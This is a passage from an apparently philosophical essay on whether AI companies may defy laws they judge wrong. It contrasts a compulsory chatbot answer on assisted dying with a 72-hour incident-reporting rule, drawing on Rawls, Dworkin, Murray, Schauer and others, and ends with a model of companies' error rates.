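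The Washington Examiner's *Is it time for civil disobedience of kludgeocratic bureaucracy?* gives a more specific test, that an ordinary person would instantly recognise the law as ridiculous. Murray admits that choosing which regulations to defy requires tricky judgment calls. Econlib (2015) points out that he does not want people to stop paying taxes, and he hopes officials will abandon trivial rules and focus on the few good things they should do.

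FEE, a libertarian foundation, summarises his moral argument as the claim that a government that has lost its citizens' trust has lost its legitimacy. According to Law & Liberty's *Why Charles Murray's Attack on the Regulatory State Isn't Enough*, he also believes that elections and legislation can no longer solve the problem. This claim is about the whole American system of government, so if true it would weaken the standing of Law A and Law B equally. But it is hard to apply to AI companies, which have had considerable success in changing bills.

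Carolina Journal's *Taking on the Sclerotic State* quotes Murray on the purposes of his proposed legal defence fund, which he would call the Madison Fund. It would defend people who are innocent of the charges against them, which is an ordinary lawful defence. It would also defend people who are "technically guilty" of violating regulations he thinks should not exist. For this second group, the fund would prolong litigation until enforcing the rule cost the agency more than it was worth, and would reimburse any fines. The Federalist Society's *By the People* adds that the fund would publicise the cases, and that Murray hopes trade associations will eventually play a similar role.

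A company that pays its own fine shows that it will give something up for its view of the law. Reimbursement removes much of that evidence, because the company gives up very little if a trade association pays, and the members can treat fines as a shared business expense. Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, suggests that "lawfare" may be a better name for the plan than "civil disobedience."

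The Center for Progressive Reform's *Corporate Crime Is Not 'Civil Disobedience'* attacks Murray's plan. It praises the people who sat in at segregated lunch counters, partly because they knew they would be punished. Companies following the plan would instead rely on agencies having too few inspectors to catch them, and those caught would use pooled money to fight the penalty.

The Center also disputes Murray's example of a senseless rule, a federal workplace regulation that requires railings around exposed stairway openings to be 42 inches high. The Center concedes that the rule may be more detailed than necessary, but points out that it exists to stop workers from falling. Probably nobody can show that 42 inches is much better than 41, but a rule that inspectors can enforce needs a number. The same is true of Law B's 72 hours. If companies could ignore every rule whose exact number looks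 arbitrary, they could ignore a great deal of safety regulation. Law A contains no such number, so by this standard it might be safer from defiance than Law B.

The Center's most serious example is the Crandall Canyon coal mine in Utah. In the two years before its roof collapsed, inspectors issued 324 citations there, 107 of them for "significant and substantial" violations. The disaster killed six miners and three rescue workers. The mine's owner, Robert Murray, who is not related to Charles, afterwards made clear that he considered nearly all federal coal regulation pointless, stupid and tyrannical.

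This example proves less than the Center suggests. The Center does not show that any of the cited violations caused the collapse, or that the owner broke the rules on principle. An ordinary person would not find rules against mine collapses ridiculous, so Charles Murray's test, applied properly, would not have excused the owner. But an owner who applied the test himself could easily have concluded that it did.

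The Center's remaining argument comes from corporate law. Directors have duties to shareholders, and paying a fine to make a point about regulation may conflict with them. Pollman (2018), in *Corporate Disobedience*, notes that the law allows people to form corporations only for lawful purposes, and that the business judgment rule, under which courts usually defer to directors' decisions, does not protect knowing violations. These obstacles apply equally to Law A and Law B. They make defiance risky for the directors but do not show that it would be morally wrong.

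### Conscience in business

Ostas (2010), in *Civil Disobedience in a Business Context*, examines whether businesses have a social obligation to obey inane laws. He defines civil disobedience broadly, as deliberately breaking the law for reasons of conscience and moral principle. The lawbreaker does not have to act in public, seek a change in the law or accept a penalty. The definition covers four forms, which Ostas calls political civil disobedience, conscientious objection, conscientious evasion and justified civil resistance. One of his examples is Harriet Tubman's Underground Railroad, which had to be secret because it helped enslaved people escape.

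"Inane" is a poor description of Law A, which is objectionable because it does something serious. A company might more naturally call Law B's deadline inane, but would still need a reason of conscience to defy it, and the cost of compliance is not one. Defying a foolish rule could meet Ostas's conditions if the rule harmed people or diverted effort from protecting them.

Loeb & Loeb's *The Case for Corporate Civil Disobedience* (2013) makes an argument of this kind against a real disclosure rule. US law required public companies to report on their use of "conflict minerals", whose sale can finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The law firm argued that the rule seriously harmed the people it was supposed to help and made companies report information they might be unable to obtain. The firm suggested a basis for avoiding the most burdensome provisions. That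 is not necessarily advice to break the rule, so the title may overstate the defiance the article recommends. Still, the rule resembles Law B much more than Law A, and the firm called resisting it "civil disobedience".

Susanna Kim Ripken comes closest to the standard account. Her 2024 article *Corporate civil disobedience* concerns organisations that intentionally break the law to protest unjust, illegitimate or discriminatory laws. If the purpose of civil disobedience is to draw attention to injustice, start a public debate and bring about reform, she writes, a corporation can arguably achieve it as well as an individual can. Her main safeguard against selfish lawbreaking is that the disobedience must always be public. She also expects companies to face legal sanctions, which can include heavy fines, the loss of vital licences and even dissolution.

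She thinks corporate civil disobedience might have some value and that people should not rule it out entirely, whereas Scheuerman would mostly rule it out for large companies in working democracies.

Ripken's conditions allow defiance of either kind of law. Open defiance is harder with Law B than with Law A, but possible. A company could announce, before anything had gone wrong, that it would report all incidents after ten days instead of three. The announcement would not reveal any incident, and the state could respond before the first late report. The company would still need to show that a three-day deadline is unjust, which is much harder than showing that it is inconvenient.

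Companies acting on a moral view can also come into conflict with laws that protect people. *Rogue Corporations* (Pace, 2020) begins with Dick's Sporting Goods, which announced in February 2018 that it would stop selling long guns to customers aged 18 to 20. Eight days later it faced a lawsuit under a Michigan civil rights law that prohibits age discrimination by businesses open to the public. If the company knew its policy broke that law, it was defying the law. Ripken's conditions would then be hard to meet, because the company objected to selling guns to young adults, not to a ban on discrimination.

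### What Murray shows about the objection

The five authors differ both in the laws they would let people break and in how they would let people break them.

| Author | Laws that people may break | Openness | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan | Laws that do an injustice which would justify the same resistance to a private person | Not required; lying can be permissible | No duty to accept it |
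| Huemer | Unjust laws, but not laws that protect individual rights | Not required | Evade it when possible |
| Murray | Pointless, stupid or tyrannical laws that an ordinary person would instantly find ridiculous | The fund publicises cases | Fight it, then have the fund reimburse it |
| Ostas | Inane laws, for reasons of conscience and moral principle | Not part of his definition | Accepting it is not part of his definition |
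| Ripken | Unjust, illegitimate or discriminatory laws | Required | Face it |

Supporters of the symmetry objection predict that a permission to disobey on grounds of conscience will spread to ordinary regulation. Murray seems to give them strong evidence, because he applies the language of the civil rights movement to rules on the height of a stair railing.

But the objection is about what a principle implies, and Murray's standard covers railings from the start, because he counts a law as bad enough if it is pointless, stupid *or* tyrannical. He does not derive that result from a principle about grave moral wrongs. Someone who would let a company defy Law A because it is tyrannical has no reason to accept defiance of pointless or stupid laws too. In that respect, Murray shows only that some writers use a looser standard.

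Murray's standard also fits the two invented laws badly, because it is designed to find trivial rules. An ordinary person is unlikely to find it ridiculous that a developer must tell the state within three days if a model escapes its control. Law A concerns assisted dying, a bitterly disputed moral question, and the many people who agree with the legislature wouldn't find that law ridiculous either.

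His book is better evidence of how businesses may talk. Together with Loeb & Loeb's article, it shows that people will call resistance to safety and disclosure rules civil disobedience when they think the label will help. A company that wanted to avoid Law B could use the same label as a company that had defied Law A for good reasons, though this might not deceive regulators, courts or the public.

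Brennan and Huemer are more relevant to the objection because each has a principle that applies to both value laws and safety regulation. They accept that a norm allowing firms to defy one also allows them to defy the other, but they find this harmless because a reasonable safety rule is not unjust enough to justify defiance. The hospital example supports their view. It is harder to accept that they also permit secrecy, since safety regulation depends so much on honest reports.

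A supporter of the middle position could keep their demanding standard and add Ripken's requirement of openness. The developer in the hospital example would then file its report on time, leave out the method of attack and tell the state what it had withheld and why.

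## The case that value laws differ from safety laws

The developer in the hospital example has a grave reason to defy a safety law, which is a problem for the view that companies may defy value laws but not safety laws. On the strong version of that view, every value law differs from every safety law in some way that justifies treating them differently. On a more modest version, companies usually have better grounds for defying value laws, so a company that defies a safety law needs a much stronger justification. Both versions draw on philosophers who mostly wrote about citizens protesting against segregation, taxes or missiles.

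### Basic liberties and economic policy

Rawls sets out the best-known limit on civil disobedience in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, which reprints sections 55 to 59 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thinks a just society follows two principles. The first gives everybody the same basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, a condition he calls the difference principle. Rawls proposes a presumption that people should disobey only over serious breaches of equal liberty or blatant breaches of fair opportunity. He thinks disputes about the difference principle should normally be left to ordinary politics.

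Rawls's reason is that some injustices are much easier to establish than others. Civil disobedience, as he defines it, appeals to the majority's sense of justice, so the majority has to be able to see the injustice. People can see that denying a minority the vote is unjust without studying the effects of a state's institutions. Judging whether a tax law wrongs the poor takes economic theory, statistics and "plain hunch", and rational people disagree. It is also hard to keep self-interest out of such judgments, and even people who manage it find it hard to convince others that they have. Rawls therefore thinks people should not normally use civil disobedience against tax laws, unless a tax is clearly designed to attack a basic liberty.

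Law B resembles a tax law in this respect. Whether 72 hours is too short depends on how long investigations take, how often early reports mislead, and what the state office does with them. Judging Law A doesn't require facts like these, because anyone can read the compulsory answer in its text.

Rawls also accepts a limited symmetry principle, under which if one minority may disobey, so may any other minority in relevantly similar circumstances. He counts circumstances as similar only if the groups have suffered the same degree of injustice for the same length of time and have made equally sincere appeals through normal politics without success. A company that defied Law A on these terms would have to accept that victims of a comparable injustice may disobey too, but not that another company may disobey just because it dislikes a deadline. Rawls adds that injured groups tend to overrate their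 own claims, so they are often wise to presume that other groups' claims are just as strong.

A large company fits this theory awkwardly. If Law A damages anyone's liberty, it mainly damages the users', so the company would be disobeying on their behalf. That need not disqualify it. *Democratic Disobedience* (Markovits 2005) describes the liberal view as allowing resistance by people whose rights a government gravely violates and by others who make common cause with them. However, Rawls thinks that the more favoured members of society, who have done well out of the political system, have an extra obligation to their fellow citizens to uphold a just constitution. The owners of a large AI company are surely among them, which counts against defying either Law A or Law B.

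The more serious difficulty is that both safety laws and value laws can fall on either side of Rawls's limit. A safety law that required developers to hold a licence and refused licences to members of one religion would blatantly breach fair opportunity, so Rawls's presumption would not protect it. A value law that only required chatbots to mention both sides of a disputed question would restrict liberty so slightly that he would probably leave it to ordinary politics.

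The limit may also be too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people could also disobey for the sake of values such as transparency, security and privacy, and a developer that disobeyed to protect hospitals would be acting for security. Rawls could treat that case as an exception, since he calls his conditions presumptions. His argument still gives outsiders a good reason to distrust a company's defiance when the alleged wrong is hard to see, as it usually is with safety rules.

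### Conscience, justice and policy

In 1983 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a paper, published as "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest", about people who were breaking the law to protest against new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. He wanted a working theory that people could use without first agreeing about the missiles, so he classified disobedience by the kind of conviction behind it. The same approach would help with Law A, because people who disagree about assisted dying might still agree about what sort of objection a company has.

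Dworkin distinguished three kinds of disobedience:

- **Integrity-based:** someone refuses to do what her conscience forbids, such as handing an escaped slave over to the authorities.
- **Justice-based:** people break the law to end a majority's oppression of a minority, as civil rights protesters did at segregated lunch counters.
- **Policy-based:** people break the law because they think a policy is dangerously unwise for everybody, including the majority that supports it. Dworkin's main example was the missile protests.

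He also separated persuasion from coercion. Persuasive disobedience gets the majority to listen to an argument it has ignored, whereas coercive disobedience makes a policy more burdensome until the majority gives it up. Someone acting from integrity may want neither, because her main aim is to avoid taking part. She may also be unable to wait for a court to rule. Rawls makes a similar point about conscientious refusal: a soldier need not carry out an inherently evil command while he appeals to a higher authority.

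Coercion is easier to defend when it is used to oppose injustice, because no majority has a right to oppress a minority. Dworkin found it hardest to defend when it is used to oppose a policy. Protesters who say only that a decision is foolish concede that the majority was entitled to make it. If they force the majority to reverse it, they override that entitlement without any injustice to point to. Aitchison (2018), in *Domination and Disobedience*, finds a similar worry in several liberal philosophers, who fear that a loud minority will replace the majority's verdict with its own.

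Dworkin's wider theory also favours treating value laws and safety laws differently. He held that people may disobey a law that wrongly invades their rights against the government. Oxford Philosophical Society's *Members' Day* contrasts an important right, such as free expression, with a trivial one, such as driving the wrong way down a one-way street. A developer's freedom to report incidents when it likes is closer to the trivial kind.

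A company's usual objection to Law B would be policy-based, because its engineers think three days is too short and everyone would be better off with five. Missing the deadline would also be coercive, because it would deny the state office the early warning it wanted, whether or not the company had persuaded anybody. An objection to Law A could more easily be integrity-based, if staff had to build a chatbot that told dying people something they believed to be false and cruel. An objection to the law that made chatbots slander a religious minority would be justice-based.

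However, integrity is a weaker excuse for a large company than for a person. People can tolerate one pupil who refuses to salute the flag partly because the rest of the class still salutes. Randle (2002), in *Direct Action*, points out that even such refusal becomes coercive when enough people join in, because the law stops working. One AI company could have that effect alone. If the most popular chatbot ignored Law A, much of the public would never hear the answer the legislature had chosen. An employee can also protect her integrity by refusing to work on the feature, without her employer having to break the law.

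Some people who sympathise with nuclear protest also dispute Dworkin's classification. A reply in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, also titled *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, welcomes his aim of developing a working theory but rejects his conclusion that such disobedience is very difficult to justify. Randle, a peace campaigner who spent a year in prison for helping to organise an attempted occupation of an American airbase, gives a reason to doubt the boundary between policy and justice. The campaigners he worked with thought that using nuclear weapons would be mass murder, a much graver charge than imprudence.

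A developer could similarly say, correctly, that publishing the hospitals' security flaw would wrong the patients as well as being unwise. Another company might oppose Law A only because customers dislike opinionated chatbots. Dworkin's theory would rule out most coercive defiance of safety rules, because most objections to those rules are that they are unwise. But the result depends on the company's objection, and a company could raise any of the three kinds of objection to a value law or a safety law.

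### Who pays for a mistake

After setting out his conditions for civil disobedience, Rawls adds that people must consider possible injury to innocent third parties. He says little more about this qualification, but it may be the most important one for AI companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that people sometimes cannot justify breaking the law they oppose, because doing so would cause far more harm than obeying it or protesting in another way.

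Suppose a company defies Law B to get more time to investigate, and its engineers underestimate how urgent the problem is. While they work, an attacker uses the same method on a second hospital. The patients there had no say in the company's decision and probably did not know about it, and a better report a week later cannot undo the harm. By contrast, if a company wrongly defies Law A, its users hear both sides of an argument that they could also find in a newspaper. A developer that conceals an incident also differs from protesters at a segregated lunch counter, who mostly put themselves at risk, because the developer's decision mostly endangers other people.

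Supporters of Law A might dispute this comparison. If they are right that assisted dying is a grave wrong, a balanced answer could help lead someone to it. The two sides disagree about the size of the risk because they disagree about the moral question, and no incident data would settle that disagreement. Still, a user who gets a balanced answer makes her own decision, which the patients in the second hospital cannot do.

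Anti-discrimination law is a harder case. A law might forbid AI systems from rating tenants lower because of their religion. This would be a value law, because it regulates which moral outlook a system may act on. If a company defies it, some people will lose homes, perhaps without learning why. The company's mistake harms them just as it harms the hospital patients, and a company that thinks religious discrimination is acceptable has no better claim to impose that harm because its disagreement is about values.

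But some safety duties protect outsiders only remotely. A company that was a week late filing the statement of major owners that New York requires would endanger almost no one. In the hospital example, obeying the safety law is more dangerous than breaking it.

Third-party risk is therefore a strong reason for companies to obey most safety regulation, and it explains why the hospital case looks like an exception. It is an equally strong reason to obey some value laws.

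### Laws that influence later votes

A democratic legislature can claim authority partly because citizens may argue against its laws and elect people to repeal them. Law A interferes with this process because citizens who ask a chatbot about assisted dying hear the position that won the last vote, and then elect the next legislature. A bad law of this sort may be harder to repeal than other bad laws because it affects what voters know about the issue. Law B leaves voters free to hear every argument against it, and its published safety frameworks give them more information to judge it by.

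Rawls gives some support to treating such laws differently. He thinks civil disobedience should preferably concern injustices that prevent other injustices from being removed. Markovits goes further and defends some disobedience as a way to repair democracy. He starts from a conception of democracy in which outvoted citizens can still regard a law as partly their own work, but only if the process has made citizens engage with one another instead of merely counting their preferences. He argues that every democracy sometimes fails at this, however well people run it. Disobedience can then help correct the failure, much as some theorists think courts should correct defects in the democratic process even when no basic right is at stake.

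The damage Law A would do depends on how much people rely on chatbots and what else they read. In a country where newspapers, doctors and churches remained free to disagree, one compulsory answer about assisted dying would probably do limited harm. A law that made chatbots praise the governing party's record before an election would do much more harm.

The obvious reply is that a company defying Law A replaces the voters' values with its own. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, makes a related complaint about the AI company Anthropic, which published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. Abiri credits the company with serious work but argues that being transparent about a choice does not make it legitimate. A team in San Francisco chose the values for models that operate in dozens of countries.

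He also cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. The public's list overlapped with the company's by roughly 50 percent. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social dimensions than the one trained on the company's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri calls this 50 percent divergence, which is a little strong, since a principle missing from one list need not contradict anything on the other. But the experiment does show that a company's values are not simply the public's.

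Aitchison defends some coercive disobedience within democracies, including to counteract powerful actors' influence on how the public forms opinions. A large AI company looks more like one of those actors than one of their victims.

The democratic argument supports defiance only when the result is a more open debate. A company that defies Law A by giving both sides can fairly answer that it is leaving the question open rather than imposing a view, although it still has to decide which arguments count as sides. A company that defied Law A to campaign for assisted dying could not give that answer.

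Some value laws make debate more open, and the same argument supports obeying them. For example, if a law required chatbots to describe every election candidate's positions fairly, a company that broke it to help its favourite would be corrupting the vote. A safety law can also restrict debate. Suppose a developer had to report incidents to a state office and could never mention them in public. Voters could not tell whether the office was doing its job, and a developer that published a careful outline of the incidents would be defying safety regulation for voters' benefit. The argument is a good one against Law A, but whether it applies to a given law depends on that law's effect on public debate, just as Christiano's limits depend on the effect on basic rights.

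### Professing a view and reporting a fact

Law B mostly makes demands that a company can meet honestly even if it disagrees with the law, just as a driver can honestly report a collision whatever she thinks of traffic law. Law A requires a company to present a moral view as its product's answer, even if everyone who built the product rejects that view. This is like requiring the driver to declare that the speed limit is just, which would force her to lie if she disagreed.

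*West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the flag-salute decision that Scalia cited in *Smith* and Markovits also cites, dealt with a wrong of this kind. The objectors were Jehovah's Witnesses. The state barred children who refused to salute from school, then punished both parent and child for the absence. The Supreme Court said the families relied on a right of self-determination "in matters that touch individual opinion and personal attitude". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Witnesses did not try to stop everyone else from saluting, and that the law now protects their refusal.

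Law B requires a company to state some opinions, since the risk assessments in a safety framework involve judgment. But the state is asking for the company's own assessment, whatever it is, which is different from writing the assessment itself and making the company sign it.

The boundary is less clear in practice, because a single disclosure law can demand both facts and something close to a confession. The conflict minerals rule that Loeb & Loeb criticised required reports and also made some companies state that their products had "not been found to be" conflict free. A federal appeals court struck down the compulsory statement in 2015 because it forced companies to accept a share of moral blame for a war, but it left most of the reporting duties in place.

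The wording of Law A matters for the same reason. "The legislature has resolved that assisted dying is always wrong" is a true statement, and a company could have its chatbot say so without endorsing the resolution. If Law A accepted that statement as an answer, the company could comply honestly, and most of this objection to the law would disappear. The full objection applies only if the chatbot must give the answer as its own view.

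It also doesn't apply to value laws that compel no expression. The law against religious discrimination in tenant ratings restricts what a system does, and a company can follow it while publicly arguing against it. Conversely, a legislature worried about advanced AI could require every chatbot to begin by telling users that AI will probably destroy humanity. This would be a safety law if the legislature meant it to prevent harm, but it would make companies assert a disputed prediction.

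This asymmetry distinguishes Law A from Law B more clearly than the others do, but it may not justify much defiance. Where courts enforce a right against compelled speech, a company can sue over Law A and has a good chance of winning, so it rarely needs to break the law. The argument matters most for defiance where courts don't protect that right or take too long to do so.

### What developers know

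The asymmetry may also run the other way. Brennan's examples of the plumber and the surgeon suggested that developers' expertise would excuse defying safety rules more readily than defying value laws.

Rawls's argument about evidence is weaker when the people disobeying are experts. He distrusts civil disobedience over economic policy because the facts are complicated and people have to guess, but a developer may not have to. Suppose a safety law requires every developer to install a particular monitoring program, and a developer's engineers discover that the program lets outsiders copy a model's weights. They can demonstrate this to a regulator on a test machine in an afternoon, whereas no such demonstration could settle the dispute over assisted dying.

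But expertise covers only part of most safety disputes. The engineers may know that half of all three-day reports name the wrong cause, but they have no more authority than other citizens to decide whether the public should accept that many errors in return for an early warning, because that is a question about how to balance harms. There are also experts outside the companies. Illinois requires an outside audit, and a regulator can hire its own engineers. When an expert's employer would save money by disobeying, other people have more reason to check her conclusions, though they may be unable to without the information the company is withholding.

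Technical knowledge can bear on value laws too. Engineers might find that training a chatbot to condemn assisted dying also makes it discourage patients from refusing treatment, which the legislature never intended. They would then be able to object as experts to the side effect, even though they had no expert opinion on the moral question.

Even if a developer judges safety rules more accurately than value laws, defying safety rules may still be riskier for outsiders, because each mistake can do more harm. Suppose the developer is right about 90 percent of the safety rules it condemns and only 50 percent of the value laws. Suppose too that wrongly defying a safety rule does 50 units of harm to outsiders on average, while wrongly defying a value law does one unit. The expected harm from mistakes is then 5 units each time the developer defies a safety rule it condemns (10 percent of 50), and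 half a unit each time it defies a value law it condemns (50 percent of one). With these error rates, mistakes over safety rules would do less expected harm only if each one were less than five times as harmful as a mistake over a value law. The figures are invented, and they leave out the good a company does by defying a law that really is bad.

The reverse asymmetry therefore gives legislators good reason to listen to developers and write technical exemptions into safety laws. It justifies defiance only in unusual cases such as the monitoring program, where the company can prove the danger, obeying the law would expose other people to it, and the regulator will not act in time.

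### Whether any difference covers the whole category

Each proposed way of distinguishing value laws from safety laws leaves out at least one value law and includes at least one safety law.

| Proposed ground for defiance | Value law it leaves out | Safety law it takes in |
|---|---|---|
| The law clearly breaches a basic liberty or fair opportunity | A duty to mention both sides of a question | A licensing rule that excludes one religion |
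| The objection comes from conscience or justice, not policy | Any value law that a company merely thinks unwise | A duty to publish the hospitals' security flaw |
| Defiance puts few outsiders at risk | A ban on religious discrimination in tenant ratings | A filing deadline for ownership statements |
| The law damages democratic debate | A duty to describe election candidates fairly | A ban on discussing incidents in public |
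| The law compels a company to profess a view | A ban on religious discrimination in tenant ratings | A compulsory prediction that AI will destroy humanity |

The arguments from third-party risk, democratic debate and compelled expression still show real moral differences between Law A and Law B. Rawls's and Dworkin's arguments still establish presumptions, though the argument from expertise weakens these where a company can prove its case. So for these two laws, the modest claim is right that a company would need a much stronger justification to defy Law B than to defy Law A.

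The ambitious claim fails, and its defenders would do better to give up the broad category of value laws and defend a narrower permission. Under it, a company could defy laws that make an AI system assert, as its own view, the state's answer to a disputed moral or political question, provided that the company leaves the question open and puts few outsiders at risk. This permission would cover Law A but not the anti-discrimination law. It might also cover the compulsory prediction about AI, even though a legislature would have passed that law for safety.

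## Whether permission depends on the law being wrong or on the company thinking so

If permission to defy a law depends on the law actually being gravely wrong, it does not cover a company that sincerely but mistakenly condemns Law B. Similarly, a guest leaving a party may take her own coat, but not any coat she believes is hers. If she takes a stranger's coat by honest mistake, nobody would call her a thief, but she still had no right to it.

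This reply to the symmetry objection is close to Raz's and does not depend on any difference between value laws and safety laws. An executive may say he is just as sure that Law B is wrong as his rival is about Law A. If permission depended on belief, he would be permitted to defy Law B. If it depends on whether the law is in fact wrong, his certainty is at most an excuse, which reduces his blame for doing something he had no permission to do.

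A permission that depends only on sincere belief covers people whether or not they are right. Fawn Hall was secretary to Oliver North, a central official in the Iran-Contra affair, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the money to Nicaraguan rebels. She told Congress that "sometimes you have to go above the written law". In *The Questions of Authority* (1992), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer compares her with a judge of the 1850s who refused to enforce the Fugitive Slave Laws. Schauer suggests that anyone who doesn't fault the judge for breaking his oath of office should not fault Hall for breaking hers, but can still say that she acted immorally. If both were sincere, a belief-based permission covers both, while a fact-based permission can cover the judge and exclude Hall, because he was right about slavery and her cause did not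 justify what she did.

American criminal law contains something close to a fact-based permission. The Model Penal Code of 1962, quoted in Larry Alexander's *The Gap* (1991), offers a defence to someone who breaks the law because she believes she must do so to avoid a harm, provided that harm is in fact greater than the one the law aims to prevent. She loses the defence if the legislature plainly meant to rule it out. The three states' AI laws carry civil penalties, so the Code would not apply to them, but it is a useful model. The defence suits the developer in the hospital example, since the legislators probably never thought about a second hospital. It is a poor fit for a company that defies Law A, because the legislature considered assisted dying and chose the answer the company rejects. A permission modelled on the Code would therefore excuse some defiance of safety laws more readily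 than defiance of Law A.

### Norms that people have to apply themselves

A company can act on the fact that a law is wrong only if it believes the law is wrong. Similarly, if a party host puts up a notice saying "Take only your own coat", guests will take the coats they think are theirs. This works because people are good at recognising their coats. If all the coats were black and the same size, many guests would go home in the wrong one. The host would then do better to issue tickets and insist on them, even when a guest without one is certain which coat is hers and is right.

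Alexander, a law professor, argues that an exception to a rule can be correct and still do more harm than good, because people may misapply it more often than they apply it correctly. Emily Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, considers an exception for every case in which the balance of reasons favours breaking a rule. This exception might work if everyone were omniscient and never reasoned badly, but fallible people will also use it when they should not.

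A fact-based norm and a belief-based norm may produce nearly the same conduct, because a company that is right about Law A and a company that is wrong about Law B will both conclude that the norm covers them and go ahead. Under the fact-based norm, regulators and the public can condemn the mistaken company afterwards, while under the belief-based norm they have to accept its sincerity as enough. The prospect of condemnation should make companies more careful, though a company that is sure it is right may not expect any.

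So the reply defeats the symmetry objection as a claim about what one principle entails, but not as a prediction about what companies would do. To answer the prediction, a defender of the permission can either show that it would do more good than harm even when fallible companies use it, or give up the public norm and claim only that a company that defies Law A may be acting rightly.

### Right to disobey, right to punish

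Schauer's work supports giving up the public norm. His 1991 article *Rules and the Rule of Law* describes what he calls the asymmetry of authority, in which it can be right for someone to disobey a rule and also right for the authority to punish her for it.

In his 1992 lecture he gives the example of a child whose parent sends him to bed at nine. The child wants to stay up until ten to help a friend with her homework. He takes his parent's greater experience into account and still concludes that helping is better. The parent thinks the help is worth less than the child supposes, and that letting him stay up will lead to more disobedience with worse excuses. If the child ought to act on his best judgment, so should the parent, and the parent's best judgment is to enforce the bedtime.

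A parent or a legislature usually has to set its policy before it knows who will disobey or why. Schauer illustrates the choice with invented figures about officials. Suppose the law forbids officials to act in 1,000 cases, and they should ideally override it in 40. If officials may decide for themselves, they override it in 100 cases, including only 30 of those 40. They make 80 mistakes, of which 70 are wrong overrides and 10 are missed ones. If the state punishes overrides harshly enough to deter them all, the only mistakes are the 40 missed overrides. A state that wants the fewest mistakes should therefore forbid overrides, even though 30 of them would have been right.

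Schauer considers two ways of enforcing such a policy. The state can punish every violation, as American courts do in a sense when they exclude illegally obtained evidence even if seizing it turned out for the best. He expects this to deter people effectively, but thinks officials would find it hard to punish someone whose disobedience had turned out well. Alternatively, the state can punish only mistaken violations, but very severely. People would then disobey only if they were almost certain that the rule was wrong and that the authorities would come to agree.

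A $1 million fine, the most that California can impose for one violation, is much too small for the selective approach. A company that put its chance of being mistaken at 10 percent would expect to lose $100,000. If defying the law were worth $10 million to the company, only a fine of more than $100 million for a mistake would deter it. Selective punishment also suits safety laws better than value laws. An attack on a second hospital, or the absence of one, is some evidence about whether the company was right to miss a deadline. No later event would show in the same way that Law A was gravely wrong, so whether the company was punished would depend on the moral opinions of whoever imposed the fine.

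In *Justifiably Punishing the Justified*, Heidi Hurd (1992) sets out the principle that nobody should be blamed or punished for a morally justified act. This principle makes punishing every violation uncomfortable. Hurd argues that the principle appears to conflict with the rule of law and with leaving policy to elected legislatures. If the conflict is real, a society has to give up at least one of the three. An attorney general who privately agreed that Law A was gravely wrong, but fined a company for defying it, would be giving up the principle about punishment. That seems less serious when the violator is a company rather than a person, since a civil fine sends nobody to prison.

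Alexander objects to selective punishment too. People who wrongly think they are justified expect to escape punishment, so the threat may not deter them. When the state does punish them, it penalises people who acted in good faith. Sherwin adds that a threat is credible only if officials are willing to carry it out, including against people whose violations were excusable given the facts they had.

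These objections make the asymmetry hard to apply, but do not refute it. Schauer returned to it in *Imposing Rules* (2005), where he argued that the morality of imposing a rule differs from the morality of following it more than people usually appreciate. The asymmetry allows someone to defend a company's defiance of Law A without asking the state to tolerate it. It also somewhat weakens the symmetry objection, because if claiming the permission does not protect a company from the fine, it matters less that a company defying Law B could make the same claim.

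### Deciding in advance to obey

A company could try to avoid the problem by adopting a policy of obeying every law and never reopening the question. Sherwin discusses a defence of such policies that draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. People have limited time to deliberate, so it can be rational to form a sensible intention and later act on it without reconsidering. A company that obeys Law B on this basis does not have to decide each time whether 72 hours is reasonable.

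Sherwin doubts that this is enough and explains why with a story by the Victorian writer W. K. Clifford. A shipowner worries that his ship isn't seaworthy, but talks himself out of the worry and sends the ship to sea with passengers aboard. It sinks, and Clifford blames him for stifling his doubts. A developer would be in a similar position if its engineers had just told it that publishing an attack method would endanger other hospitals, and it refused to consider the matter because company policy was to obey the law.

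Schauer proposes a compromise he calls presumptive positivism, mainly to describe how American judges treat legal rules. They follow a rule without fully investigating whether it gives the best result, but they take a quick look and depart from it if they find a particularly strong reason to. A company could likewise consider its engineers' warning about the hospitals without searching each safety law for faults.

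Alexander points out that the compromise still produces some wrong results. If breaking a rule would be better, but not by enough to overcome the presumption, the company has to obey even though disobeying would be right. Whether the presumption is worth having despite these results depends on how many mistakes it prevents.

### A model of a company's mistakes

Schauer's figures count every mistake as equally bad, which is one reason he calls his model crude. A slightly fuller model for companies uses five quantities:

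- *p* is the share of laws that are gravely wrong.
- *d* is the share of gravely wrong laws that the company detects.
- *f* is the share of sound laws that it wrongly condemns.
- *W* is the cost of obeying a gravely wrong law.
- *L* is the cost of defying a sound law.

"Sound" here means any law the company ought to obey, including a rather foolish one. All the figures in the model are invented.

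Suppose that 5 percent of laws are gravely wrong, and that a company detects 90 percent of these but also mistakes 10 percent of sound laws for gravely wrong ones. Out of 1,000 laws, 50 are gravely wrong, and the company defies 45 of them. The other 950 are sound, and it defies 95 of those. Only 45 of the 140 laws it defies, or about 32 percent, are gravely wrong. The company classifies nine laws in ten correctly, but about two-thirds of the laws it defies are sound because sound laws are so much more common.

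If bias makes the company condemn 20 percent of sound laws instead of 10, the share of defied laws that are gravely wrong falls to about 19 percent. A stricter standard of proof raises that share. If the company defies a law only when the case against it is overwhelming, it might detect just 60 percent of gravely wrong laws but condemn only 1 percent of sound ones. About 76 percent of the laws it defies would then be gravely wrong.

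| | Ordinary standard | Ordinary standard with bias | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely wrong laws detected (*d*) | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Sound laws condemned (*f*) | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Gravely wrong laws defied, out of 50 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Sound laws defied, out of 950 | 95 | 190 | 9.5 |
| Share of defied laws that are really wrong | 32% | 19% | 76% |
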